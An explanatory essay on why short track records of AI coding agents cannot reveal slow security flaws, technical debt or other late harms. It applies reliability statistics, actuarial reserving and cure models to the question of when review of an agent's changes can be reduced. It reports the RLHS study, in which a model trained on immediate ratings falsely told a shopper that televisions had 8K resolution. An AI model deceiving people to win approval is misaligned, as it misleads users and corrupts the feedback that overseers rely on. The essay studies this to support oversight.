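# Delayed and latent harms that short AI track records cannot reveal

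## Why a good verdict today can miss a harm that appears later

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run programs, edit files, send messages or place orders, as well as write text. Organisations that use agents usually have a person or a separate system review proposed actions or their results and accept or refuse them. An agent's track record is the set of actions it has taken so far, with the verdict on each. A long run of good verdicts is the standard argument for reviewing an agent less. That argument is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't account for harm that appears only after the verdict.

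Suppose a software company runs a coding agent. Over six months its engineers have accepted 1,000 of the agent's changes, the tests pass, and nobody knows of any harm from them. An engineer still reads every change before merging it into the shared code. The manager responsible for the agent's work wants to stop this review because it takes hours of skilled time and rarely finds a problem.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write every line of a product. Three engineers, later seven, merged about 1,500 changes in five months. Human review is optional, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Hundreds of colleagues have used the product, so the good results are real. But Lopopolo says the team does not yet know how the architecture of such a system will hold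 up over years. The team could hardly have known, since the oldest code was less than six months old when he wrote.

### What the evaluator has in front of it

One way to organise the checking is to divide the work among separate components. In Drexler's open agency model, generative models produce varied proposals, independent critics help to choose among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. In the company above, the agent proposes a change, the test suite and the engineer evaluate it, and the release system puts it into service.

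Having one party propose a plan and another judge it helps a good deal with some failures, because the plan must be in a form someone else can read and its author doesn't judge it. But the evaluator still has no information from the future. An engineer reviewing an agent's code change has the text of the change, the agent's description of it, the test results and some knowledge of the rest of the code. The engineer can't see the attacker who will probe the change next spring or the hundreds of later changes that will depend on it, so the verdict is only a forecast about them.

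Verdicts given before the outcome is known can be wrong in a systematic direction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise shoppers, with a larger model standing in for both the shopper and the rater. The purchase score was −1 if the item failed the shopper's requirement, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. When the rater gave its verdict straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. One model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before giving its verdict, satisfaction and the purchase score rose together.

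Their explanation is that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen next, and the advice itself influences that expectation. The numbers do not apply to code review, because these shoppers were mostly simulated (a study with human participants found an effect in the same direction) and could not inspect the goods, whereas an engineer can read and run the change. The mechanism applies better, at least where the agent also writes the summary that the engineer reads first.

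Published success rates for coding agents can have the same early cutoff. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A session counted as a verified success if a classifier judged from the transcript that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit (a saved change). Anthropic says it cannot measure what happened afterwards, including whether anyone used the code or threw it away.

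### Latent, delayed and cumulative harm

A late harm is one that people recognise only after they have judged the action that caused it to be good. Late harms arise in different ways, and a better review at the time of that judgment would catch only some kinds.

A latent harm is a defect present from the start that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose change 212 adds a page for downloading invoices but doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the customer requesting it. The page still works for customers downloading their own invoices. The flaw is in the code the engineer read, so a more careful review might have caught it.

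A delayed harm has not yet happened when the reviewer judges the action. A trading agent that sells insurance against a market crash collects a fee every month, and reviewers correctly find a profit each month until a crash causes a loss. They could not find that loss by inspecting the earlier accounts, although they could have asked how large it might get.

Cumulative harm is serious in total, though each action adds a negligible amount. For example, a coding agent may copy the twenty lines of a discount rule instead of reusing them. One copy hardly matters, but once there are 150, changing the rule takes a week. A reviewer may have judged each change correctly and still missed the harm they add up to. Shortcuts like these, which make working software harder to change later, are called technical debt. Engineers can also gradually lose their understanding of their own code as they read less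 of it.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this last point in *Position* about the use of language models for advice on people's personal lives. They argue that single-session tests miss the harm from small nudges repeated over weeks. They cite families who described growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people, but who could seldom identify one disastrous reply. The cases are anecdotal and do not involve code, but an evaluator who looked at one reply at a time would have had as little to object to as the engineer has with the twenty copied lines.

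It also helps to distinguish when the damage begins, when somebody could first detect the problem, and when somebody traces it to the action. These times can be years apart, and their order is not fixed.

| Example | Damage begins | Somebody could detect the problem | Somebody traces it to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on invoices (latent) | When a stranger first downloads another customer's invoice | From the day of the merge, by looking in the right place | When an investigation follows the leak back to change 212 |
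| Insurance against a crash (delayed) | On the day of the crash | The exposure from the first sale, the loss only on the day | Soon after, because the account lists the positions |
| Copied discount rule (cumulative) | Gradually, with no clear first day | Once somebody counts the copies, or notices that changes take longer | Perhaps never, since no single copy is to blame |

The evaluation lag is the time between someone judging an action good and someone recognising its harm, which includes tracing the harm back to the action. Until someone connects the leaked invoices with change 212, that change stays in the track record as a success, even if the whole company knows about the leak. The lag can also end before any damage is done, if an auditor finds the missing check before a stranger does.

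Ordinary statistics tend not to trace a fault back to the work that produced it. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months of its data. That may well reflect better code, but the share also falls when people take up other kinds of work, as they did here with data analysis and writing. The classification also does not connect a repair with the session that produced the fault.

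The 1,000 changes are still good evidence about failures that show within hours, such as a broken build or a page that will not load. For slower harms, their value as evidence depends on how old the changes are compared with how long the harm takes to appear, and the agent wrote some of them last week.

### How review loosens with experience

The owner's wish is common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions ran roughly 20% of sessions on full automatic approval, rising gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.) Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when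 something goes wrong.

That is a plausible reading, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop looking. But users can interrupt only in response to something they notice while the agent is running, and they have no reason to interrupt over an invoice page that works. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

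Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people configuring the product to their preferences, as Anthropic notes. Automatic approval of an agent's steps also differs from merging its work unread, since a user can let the agent run freely and then review the finished change line by line.

The study has no data on late harms, because Anthropic counted approvals and interruptions and did not follow the work afterwards. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so none of them had used the product for more than about five months when the study was published in February 2026. Anthropic measured experience by number of sessions, and a frequent user can complete 750 sessions in a few months.

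Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers had built themselves, but it could see only single uses of a tool, not how they combined over time, so it could not detect cumulative harm. It estimated that only 0.8% of these actions were irreversible, but an action that is reversible when it is assessed may not stay that way. Change 212, for example, takes a minute to undo, but it becomes irreversible once somebody downloads the invoices.

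Later figures from the same developer suggest that many of the approvals were habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each received a request to run a plainly dangerous command partway through a session. The testers blocked about 17% of these requests early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures to announce an automated check that replaces the requests, so it had an interest in showing that the requests work poorly. The testers were also not working on their own code.

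If reviewers approve by reflex, the owner loses little by ending that kind of approval, but 1,000 acceptances may also contain much less scrutiny than the count suggests. An automated check like Anthropic's does not fill the gap for late harms either. It aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and copying a discount rule is none of these.

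*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), expert guidance with more than 100 contributors, also allows organisations to relax approval requirements as performance data show an agent to be reliable. Its research priorities include when and how oversight changes once people put agents to real use.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, turn the idea into an explicit rule. For each skill, their system takes a window W of consecutive outputs and computes the correction rate:

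ρ(W) = (outputs in W that needed a human correction) / (all outputs in W)

The agent moves up a level of autonomy if this rate is at or below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a person then signs off. Where a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs must also pass it. If the rate climbs too high, the agent automatically moves back down.

The rule does not take the age of the outputs into account. An output counts as uncorrected if nobody corrected it during review, even if a flaw surfaces a year later. The company's agent produces between five and six changes a day. With windows of 50 changes (Weber and Taneja leave the size open), it would fill the comparison's four windows in about five weeks.

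One danger Weber and Taneja see in their rule is that a low correction rate may come from a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend monitoring reviewers, with occasional planted test cases. This is worth doing to address inattention, but an attentive reviewer can also miss a loss that has not happened yet. Their evidence comes from a small proof of concept, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, which tested the quality scoring and the recovery from a shift in topics but not the promotion rule.

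### The decision the owner has to make

The company's owner has to decide which review to reduce, by how much, and after how long. Asking only whether to "stop reviewing" is too coarse, because one reading of a change serves several purposes.

The 1,000 changes are meaningful evidence about failures that show quickly, which an engineer guards against by confirming that a change does what it should. They may prove very little about latent harms such as a missing permission check, even after six months without an incident. Reading each change by itself was never much protection against ending up with 150 copies of a discount rule, and another year of it would not help, so somebody has to look at the whole code base now and then.

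The owner could also reduce review without ending it, by having an engineer read one change in five, or only those that touch customers' data. How long to wait before reducing a particular review depends on how long the harm it guards against takes to appear. That delay is no shorter when an agent works faster and produces its next thousand changes in a month.

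## How much a young record proves

The manager with 1,000 accepted changes and no known harm wants to estimate how likely a change is to cause harm. The observed rate is zero, but that doesn't rule out a harmful change. The record looks very strong by a quick rule that statisticians use for such cases. But the rule ignores the age of the changes, and correcting for age makes the result far weaker for slow harms.

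### The rule of three

Suppose each change is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and any harm would be visible by now. The chance that n changes are all harmless is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, a clean run of 1,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 23,000, so the manager can rule that value out. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 37%, and a clean run would be unremarkable. By convention the line falls where the chance of a clean run is 5%:

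(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 1,000 changes, the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.3%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) urged surgeons to apply this rule to their own good results. It used published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The rule is a close approximation above about 30 cases, and even at 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact figure of 14%.

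An injured blood vessel usually becomes apparent quickly, so it is reasonable to count every operation as a full trial. The rule also counts last week's code change as a full trial, even though a missing permission check in it has had almost no chance to become apparent.

### Discounting for youth

The correction needs the lag distribution F(a), the share of harmful actions whose harm somebody has recognised by the time the action is a years old. A change of age a is harmful with probability p, and if it is harmful, somebody has recognised the harm by now with probability F(a). So it has produced a recognised harm with probability p × F(a). Adding this up over the whole record gives

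expected number of recognised harms = p × [F(a₁) + F(a₂) + … + F(aₙ)] = p × M

The sum M is the mature exposure of the record. A change old enough for any harm to have surfaced adds 1 to M, and a change merged this morning adds almost nothing.

The chance of a clean record is now the product of the terms 1 − p × F(a), one for each change, which is close to e^(−pM). Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the corrected bound:

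p ≈ 3/M

The approximation is slightly cautious, because 1 − x is never larger than e^(−x). If every change is fully mature, M equals n and the formula reduces to the ordinary rule of three.

Now take the company's 1,000 changes, spread evenly over six months, and suppose the lag is exponential with a mean of four years. (The four years are a rough figure for security flaws, whose source the next section examines.) An exponential lag means that a hidden flaw is equally likely to surface in any given month, however long it has been there already. Then F(a) = 1 − e^(−a/4), which is 12% for the oldest change and 2% for one that is a month old. The average over the record is

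1 − (4/0.5) × (1 − e^(−0.5/4)) ≈ 0.06

So M is about 60 and the bound is 3/60, or 5%. For harms this slow, 1,000 young changes give about as much evidence as 60 old ones. The record is compatible with 50 of the 1,000 changes being harmful. About three of those 50 harms would normally have surfaced by now, but with a bit of luck none would have.

When a record is short compared with the lag, M is roughly the total age of all the changes divided by the mean lag. Here the average change is three months old, so the total age is 250 years. Dividing that by the mean lag of four years gives an M of about 62.5.

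If one harm has already surfaced, the same reasoning works with 4.74 in place of 3, and the bound rises to about 8%. (The 4.74 is the expected count at which seeing one harm or none has a 5% chance.)

Most of M comes from the oldest work. The changes from the first month contribute about 18 of the 60, and those from the latest month contribute less than 2. If the developer replaced the agent's underlying model halfway through the six months, three quarters of the evidence concerns a model that the company no longer uses. The 500 changes by the current model have an M of only 15, so the bound for that model is about 20%.

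It is fair to object that a 5% bound is far too pessimistic, because everyone involved knows something about how often code changes go wrong. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But suppose doctors had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that it was less than five times as risky. Combining that expectation with the data from the 167 patients by Bayes' rule lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

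The answer then depends heavily on the prior expectation. Even among priors meant to express ignorance, Winkler and colleagues found upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%. In one family of priors the bound is 3/(n + b), where b works like a number of imaginary earlier cases without harm. With M in place of n, an owner who sets b at 1,000 gets a bound of 0.28%, and the imaginary cases make up nearly all of the denominator. That choice of b may still be legitimate if the company has years of data on its engineers and good reason to think that the agent makes similar mistakes at a similar rate. The company should then state b next to M, so that others can see how little the agent's own record contributes.

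They also warn against treating an upper bound as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking 3/13,000 as the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower and gave 5.3%, so using the upper bound had made the disorder look too unlikely. Similarly, if the agent's upper bound is 5% and the engineers' long record puts them at 1%, the agent's record is still too short to show whether it is worse.

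### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the harms are independent. An agent's mistakes often aren't, since it may solve the same kind of task in the same way every time. In an extreme case, the 1,000 changes consist of 50 batches of 20, each batch copies one template, and a flaw in the template would come to light in all 20 at once. The record then contains only 50 independent trials, M drops from 60 to 3, and the bound is 100%. Real code will fall somewhere between this case and full independence. A shared trigger also makes harms dependent. If many flaws can be exploited only with the same new attack technique, six months without harm before anyone invents it are very little evidence that the flaws are absent.

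The bound also depends on knowing F. If the mean lag is eight years instead of four, the bound roughly doubles to 10%. An error in the shape of F can matter much more. With an exponential lag, flaws surface at their full rate from the first day. But the chance of surfacing might instead start at zero and rise in proportion to the flaw's age, for example if attackers take an interest only once a product has many customers. In that case, with the same mean of four years, M falls to about 4 and the bound rises to 74%.

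The shape of F also determines whether a fast agent can make up for a short history. If the lag is exponential, ten times as many changes in the same six months give an M of 600 and a bound of 0.5%. More changes can make up for a shorter wait only to the extent that a known share of harms surfaces within months. If none surfaces in the first year, M is zero after six months, whether the agent has made 1,000 changes or a million.

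The third assumption is that people notice harms when they surface and trace them to the right change. F includes only recognised harms, so if half of all leaks are never traced, F levels off at one half. M is then 30, and the bound is again about 10%. When a study claims that a treatment had no ill effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the investigators followed for how long. The ordinary rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but not for the length of follow-up or the thoroughness of detection.

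A change in how closely people monitor something can also look like a change in the thing itself. In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe a transplant trial that actively monitored 48 patients for one year and collected information less systematically after that. Using all 1.6 years of data, they found little sign of a group of long-term survivors. When they cut the data off at one year, they reached the opposite conclusion. A coding team that watches a new feature closely for its first three months and then waits for complaints also has data that became less systematic partway through.

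### Why the harms found so far mislead about the lag

All this depends on F. If we estimate F from how long known harms took to surface, perhaps on another team, the estimate will be skewed toward quick harms, because the slow ones have not surfaced yet.

Take 1,000 changes, all exactly one year old, of which 100 are harmful, and let the true lag again be exponential with a mean of four years. About 22 of the harms have surfaced by now, and their average lag is

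4 − e^(−1/4) / (1 − e^(−1/4)) ≈ 0.48 years

The mean lag observed in a one-year record cannot exceed a year, however long the true mean is. An analyst who takes the observed 0.48 years as the true mean will calculate that 88% of harms surface within a year, and will infer from the 22 known harms that there are 25 in total, with three left to find, when there are actually 78 left.

Statisticians call this right truncation, and much of the work on it comes from epidemics. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, give the example of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 20 March is in that group only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within 5. The later patients therefore seem to have died faster, even if the disease had not changed.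 Similarly, a software team can easily mistake right truncation for better monitoring, because the known flaws in this year's changes were all found within a year, while those in changes from three years ago could have taken up to three years to find.

Truncation can cause sizeable errors in real data. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, cite an analysis of early COVID-19 cases in which the mean time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from ten days to fourteen. They also cite a finding that the uncorrected mean can be up to 50% too low when an epidemic is growing fast and the delays are fairly long. A company that gives its agent more work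 every month is in a similar position, since most of its changes are always recent.

The correction compares each observed lag with the longest lag that anyone could have observed for that case. It divides the probability of a lag of t by F at the case's present age, which gives the probability of that lag among those short enough to have been seen. An analyst who knows that the lag is exponentially distributed can then work back from 0.48 years to a mean of four.

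In practice this may not help much. If all the changes are one year old, a true mean lag of two years gives an observed average lag of 0.46 years, and a true mean of eight years gives 0.49, a difference of about 11 days. With 22 harms, chance alone moves the observed average by about 22 days in either direction, so 22 harms are too few to distinguish a two-year mean from an eight-year one. That requires older changes, and the best-developed methods for those come from insurance.

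### How insurers count claims that nobody has reported

When an insurer closes its books in December, it owes money for accidents that nobody has reported to it yet. Insurers call these claims "incurred but not reported" and set money aside for them. As Friedland (2010) explains in *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, a textbook for actuaries, an insurer may not know for years or even decades the true cost of the policies it sold.

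When the estimate is too low, she writes, the insurer believes that its past business cost less than it did and cuts its prices. The lower prices attract more customers who pay too little, and the insurer may eventually fail. An owner runs the same risk by loosening review because few harms have been reported, then giving the agent more work because review no longer slows it down. After several insolvencies that involved inadequate reserves, American regulators began to require a qualified actuary to sign an opinion on an insurer's reserves. Nothing comparable exists for an agent's track record, as far as the sources here show.

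The standard method of estimation is the chain ladder. Suppose the company has an older product with four years of changes and has recorded when people recognised each security flaw. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity all changes from one year count as merged on the same day. The four middle columns give the cumulative number of recognised flaws.

| Changes merged | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | Projected total at 4 years | Still to come |
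|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years ago | 20 | 36 | 48 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 years ago | 25 | 44 | 56 | | 63 | 7 |
| 2 years ago | 30 | 55 | | | 80 | 25 |
| 1 year ago | 20 | | | | 53 | 33 |

The first step is to find how much the count typically grows from one year to the next, using only the rows that have reached both ages. From the first year to the second, the total for the three older rows grew from 20 + 25 + 30 = 75 flaws to 36 + 44 + 55 = 135, a factor of 1.8. From the second to the third, the total for two rows grew from 80 to 104, a factor of 1.3. From the third to the fourth, the count for the only available row grew from 48 to 54, a factor of 1.125.

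The second step is to multiply each row's latest count by the factors for the ages it has not yet reached. The youngest row's count becomes 20 × 1.8 × 1.3 × 1.125, or about 53. People have recognised 185 flaws across all four rows and should expect to recognise about 65 more by the time each row is four years old. More than half of those 65 are in the youngest row, which looks no worse than the oldest row did at the same age.

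The same factors give F. Of the flaws that surface within four years, 1/1.125 = 89% surface within three years, 68% within two and 38% within one. These figures are already corrected for truncation, because each factor compares only rows that are old enough. Seaman and colleagues describe an estimator for epidemics that runs time backwards. It calculates the share of the flaws known by the end of the second year that surfaced during that year (60 of 135), does the same for each later year, subtracts each share from 1, and multiplies the results together, which again gives 38%. *Continuous chain-ladder with paid data* (2019) derives the insurers' method from the same time reversal, and *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) warns that lags estimated without such a correction are too short.

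The chain ladder assumes that a flaw merged this year will take as long to surface as one merged four years ago. *Modeling the number of hidden events subject to observation delay* (2018) reports that this assumption failed for insurance claims at the level of single days, and that one version of the method badly underestimated unreported claims around holidays. For code, the assumption is more likely to fail because a new scanner shortens the lag or because engineers read less of the code, which would lengthen it. If engineers read less, the old factors underestimate the number of hidden flaws. *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017), which adapts the chain ladder to case counts in Brazil, lets the delay differ between regions. A company could do the same for different kinds of flaw, if it has enough flaws of each kind.

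The triangle also ends after four years. If the true lag is exponential with a mean of four years, 37% of flaws surface after the triangle ends. Actuaries multiply by a further "tail factor" to allow for such late claims, but they have to get this factor from a source other than the triangle. A tail factor of 1.5 raises the expected total from 250 flaws to 375 and lowers F after one year from 38% to 25%. *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring an observed period longer than the longest possible delay.

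The chain ladder multiplies the harms found so far, so it always projects zero for a clean record, and the company can't apply it to the agent's 1,000 changes. The company can instead estimate F from the older product, use it to calculate M, and then calculate 3/M for the agent. Actuaries do something similar for new business, using a method that Bornhuetter and Ferguson published in 1972. They take an expected total from outside the record and count the share that would not have surfaced yet as still to come. If the company expected 1% of the agent's changes to be harmful, that would be ten changes. At an average F of 6%, about nine of them would still be hidden after six months, so a clean record over that time would hardly change the expectation.

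### Cure models and the test for sufficient follow-up

Medical statisticians have had to deal with a closely related question since the 1940s. Some patients are cured and will never relapse, while others will relapse but have not done so yet, and on any given day the two groups look alike. In a mixture cure model, the share of patients without a relapse at time t is the cured share plus the share of uncured patients whose relapse is still to come. Applied to code, with harmless changes in the place of cured patients, this becomes

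share of changes with no recognised harm at age a = (1 − p) + p × (1 − F(a))

The value 3/M came from this model. In the medical literature, p and F are both unknown, and the aim is to estimate them together from one set of patients.

If researchers follow patients for long enough, they can estimate what share are cured. As relapses become rarer, the curve of relapse-free patients levels off, and the height of the plateau is the cured share. If researchers stop too early, they count patients who would have relapsed later as cured. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at an earlier and a later date, in which the early estimates of mean survival could differ meaningfully from the later ones, in an unpredictable direction. Yuen and Musta (2024) point out in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that judging the plateau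 by eye is also risky, because the curve can stay flat for a long time before the last relapses happen.

Follow-up is sufficient when the longest observation time is at least as long as the longest time to relapse. In the early 1990s, Maller and Zhou proposed a test for this based on the length of the event-free period at the end of the data. If events were frequent and then stopped for a long time, there are probably no more to come.

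Mudunkotuwa and colleagues work through a leukaemia trial with 261 patients in the relevant group, where an event was death, relapse or failure of the initial treatment. The longest follow-up was 2,659 days and the last event came on day 1,679, which left 980 days without an event. There were 19 events in the 980 days up to and including the last one. A revised version of the test for sufficient follow-up, which dates from 1996 but has only recently become easy to use, requires more than 9.41 events in that period, so the trial's follow-up counts as sufficient.

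The original test was far more lenient. Follow-up passed if (1 − N/n)^n was below 0.05, where N is the number of events in that stretch. For a few hundred patients or more, three events are enough. Suppose a company's oldest change is twelve months old, and four flaws among 1,000 changes surfaced within four months of merging and none surfaced later. The stretch before the last event covers all four flaws, so the result is 0.018. This year of follow-up would pass the original test but fail the revised one, because four is less than 9.41, and for security flaws the revised test surely gives the better answer.

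Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes*, found in simulations that even the revised version of the test exceeds its stated error rate, especially as follow-up gets longer. Their own test compares the height of the plateau with an extrapolation of the curve beyond the end of the data. Yuen and Musta instead relax the condition, so that follow-up can count as sufficient even if some uncured patients have yet to relapse, as long as their share is within a small limit set by the user. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) extends this kind of testing to data that fall into categories, which is useful because follow-up long enough for one kind of harm may be much too short for another.

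These tests also start from different assumptions. Maller and Zhou assume that follow-up is too short unless the data show otherwise. Xie and colleagues assume the opposite, as do Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time*. A small data set rarely has the power to overturn either assumption. An owner with few recorded harms who uses one of the newer tests will therefore often find no evidence of a problem, and could easily mistake this for evidence that the record is old enough. Maller and Zhou's assumption is safer for a decision about reducing review.

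Silva-Resende and colleagues give owners a formula for how much longer to wait. The owner chooses what share of the eventual events may still be outstanding, and a fitted model gives the time at which the outstanding share falls to that level. If the lag is exponential with a mean of four years and the chosen share is 5%, that time is 4 × ln 20, or about twelve years.

They also let the user set the tolerance as a distance from the plateau in the whole population, and show that this agrees with the other method after a conversion. The conversion is easy to get wrong for rare harms. If 5% of changes are harmful, a tolerance of one percentage point in the whole population leaves up to a fifth of the harmful changes undiscovered, and the wait drops to just over six years. With a tolerance of five points, the condition is met on the day of the merge, before anyone has discovered any harmful changes.

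None of these tests works on a clean record, because each needs some events to calculate from. Twelve years is also longer than any coding agent has existed. So for slow harms, the owner has to act on a record too short to reveal them.

### What to report when the record is shorter than the lag

An agent's record can be used to estimate the product p × F(a) for ages up to that of the oldest change, but not to separate p from the part of F beyond that age. The table gives M and the 95% upper bound for the same 1,000 clean changes under several assumptions about the lag. All rows but the last use an exponential lag.

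| Assumed mean lag | Mature exposure M | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 962 | 0.3% |
| 1 year | 213 | 1.4% |
| 2 years | 115 | 2.6% |
| 4 years | 60 | 5.0% |
| 8 years | 31 | 9.8% |
| 4 years, with the chance of surfacing rising from zero | 4 | 74% |

In every row, an agent whose harm rate equalled the bound would be expected to have produced three recognised harms by now. Three such harms would therefore be as consistent with an agent with 1.4% harmful changes and a mean lag of one year as with one with 9.8% and eight years. Only the timing of the harms could help distinguish the two. The rate at which flaws surface drops by 39% over a change's first six months with the shorter lag and by 6% with the longer one, but three events are too few to reveal that difference.

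Fitting a curve doesn't solve the problem. Software will return estimates of both p and F, but the estimate of the late part of F comes from the formula the analyst chose. Seaman and colleagues warn against taking comfort from a good fit, since one can check the fit only over the period observed. They also point out that delays may have two peaks, for example if doctors keep some very ill patients alive on ventilators for a long time. The same may well be true of code, where the first curious customer finds some flaws and only a determined attacker finds others later.

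Estimating how often harm comes to light within three months of a change requires no assumption about the lag. Half of the 1,000 changes are at least three months old, and nobody recognised any harm from them in their first three months. By the rule of three, the share of changes whose harm comes to light within three months is below 3/500, or 0.6%. This assumes that the harms are independent and that the agent has stayed the same, but it may be all the owner needs for broken pages and failed payments.

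For slower harms, the company should report the bound under several lags, including at least one it considers pessimistic, and say which harms each lag is meant to describe. The 0.3% in the first row may justify a lighter check of whether each change works, but the 5% in the fourth hardly justifies dropping the security check. M will rise as the changes age and the agent adds new ones, and an audit that finds old flaws early can raise it sooner.

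The owner can also run the calculation in reverse, to find the longest mean lag at which the decision would still be justified. Suppose the owner would accept a harm rate of up to 2%. That requires an M of 150, which these 1,000 changes reach only if the mean lag is about a year and a half or less. The owner then doesn't need to guess F exactly, and can look for evidence on whether the harm usually surfaces within a year and a half.

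## Security flaws in code the AI wrote

The four-year mean lag in the last section comes from research on security flaws. Researchers can often date these flaws fairly well, because software projects keep a record of every change to their code. Most of the data on how long flaws last comes from code that people wrote before coding agents existed. The data on code written by agents goes back only about a year, so it can't yet include flaws that take longer than that to find.

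### How a flaw gets past the tests and the reviewer

The invoice page in change 212 doesn't check whose invoice it is. The agent writes a test in which a customer logs in and downloads an invoice, and the test passes. A test that exposed the flaw would have to log in as one customer and request another customer's invoice, and an agent that forgot the check is unlikely to write that test. The engineer then reads fifty lines that all do what the description says, and can catch the flaw only by noticing that a line is missing.

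Many security flaws can be fixed by changing a few lines of code. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues looked at how developers had repaired a sample of known flaws. The median fix added ten lines and deleted four. The most common repair, in 27% of cases, was to add or improve a check on data from outside the program.

Once the engineer has merged the change, the flaw stays hidden until somebody tries a different invoice number in the web address. Even then, the server will probably log the request as an ordinary download. Developers keep working on the same code without noticing the problem. In the projects that Iannone and colleagues studied, developers changed the affected files a median of nine times before the flaw was gone.

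They also found that 61% of flaws took more than one commit to create. For example, a function that fetches any invoice by its number is harmless while only the accounts department can use it, but becomes a flaw when a later change opens it to customers. Both changes may look reasonable to a reviewer who sees them separately. That figure of 61% is probably too high. When the researchers checked a sample of their pairings of flaws and commits by hand, only 68% were right, mostly because developers had mixed security fixes with unrelated work.

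### How long flaws lasted in human-written code

The four-year figure comes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* by Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022). They studied 11 large open-source projects, mostly written in C or C++, and collected 5,914 vulnerabilities. Each had a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of known flaws. They defined a flaw's lifetime as the time from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it.

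The date a flaw was introduced is harder to find than the date it was fixed. The researchers used a standard command, git blame, to find which commit had last changed each line that the fix removed. Where the fix only added lines, such as a missing check, they traced the lines next to the addition. This usually gave several candidate commits, so they averaged the commit dates, weighting each by the number of lines traced to it. For example, if three lines trace to March 2018 and one traces to March 2022, the estimate is March 2019.

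The researchers tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins others had already identified. The estimates were on average 117 days too long, compared with a true mean of 1,248 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, so they report only averages over at least 20 flaws.

The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about 4.1 years, with large differences between projects:

| Project | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
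|---|---|---|
| Chromium (the code base of the Chrome browser) | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| Tcpdump (network analysis tool) | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All flaws | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

Flaw lifetimes in this table closely follow the age of the code, since a three-year-old project cannot contain a seven-year-old flaw. The lifetimes are therefore not a sound basis for ranking the projects by security.

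Across all projects, an exponential curve fits the flaws' lifetimes well up to about 4,200 days, which covers 94% of the data. The early part of the curve matters most for a young record. Developers had fixed 10% of the flaws by day 188, but the curve predicts 12%. If we use the measured 10% and assume that fixes accumulated evenly over those six months, the bound on the company's 1,000 changes rises from 5% to about 6%.

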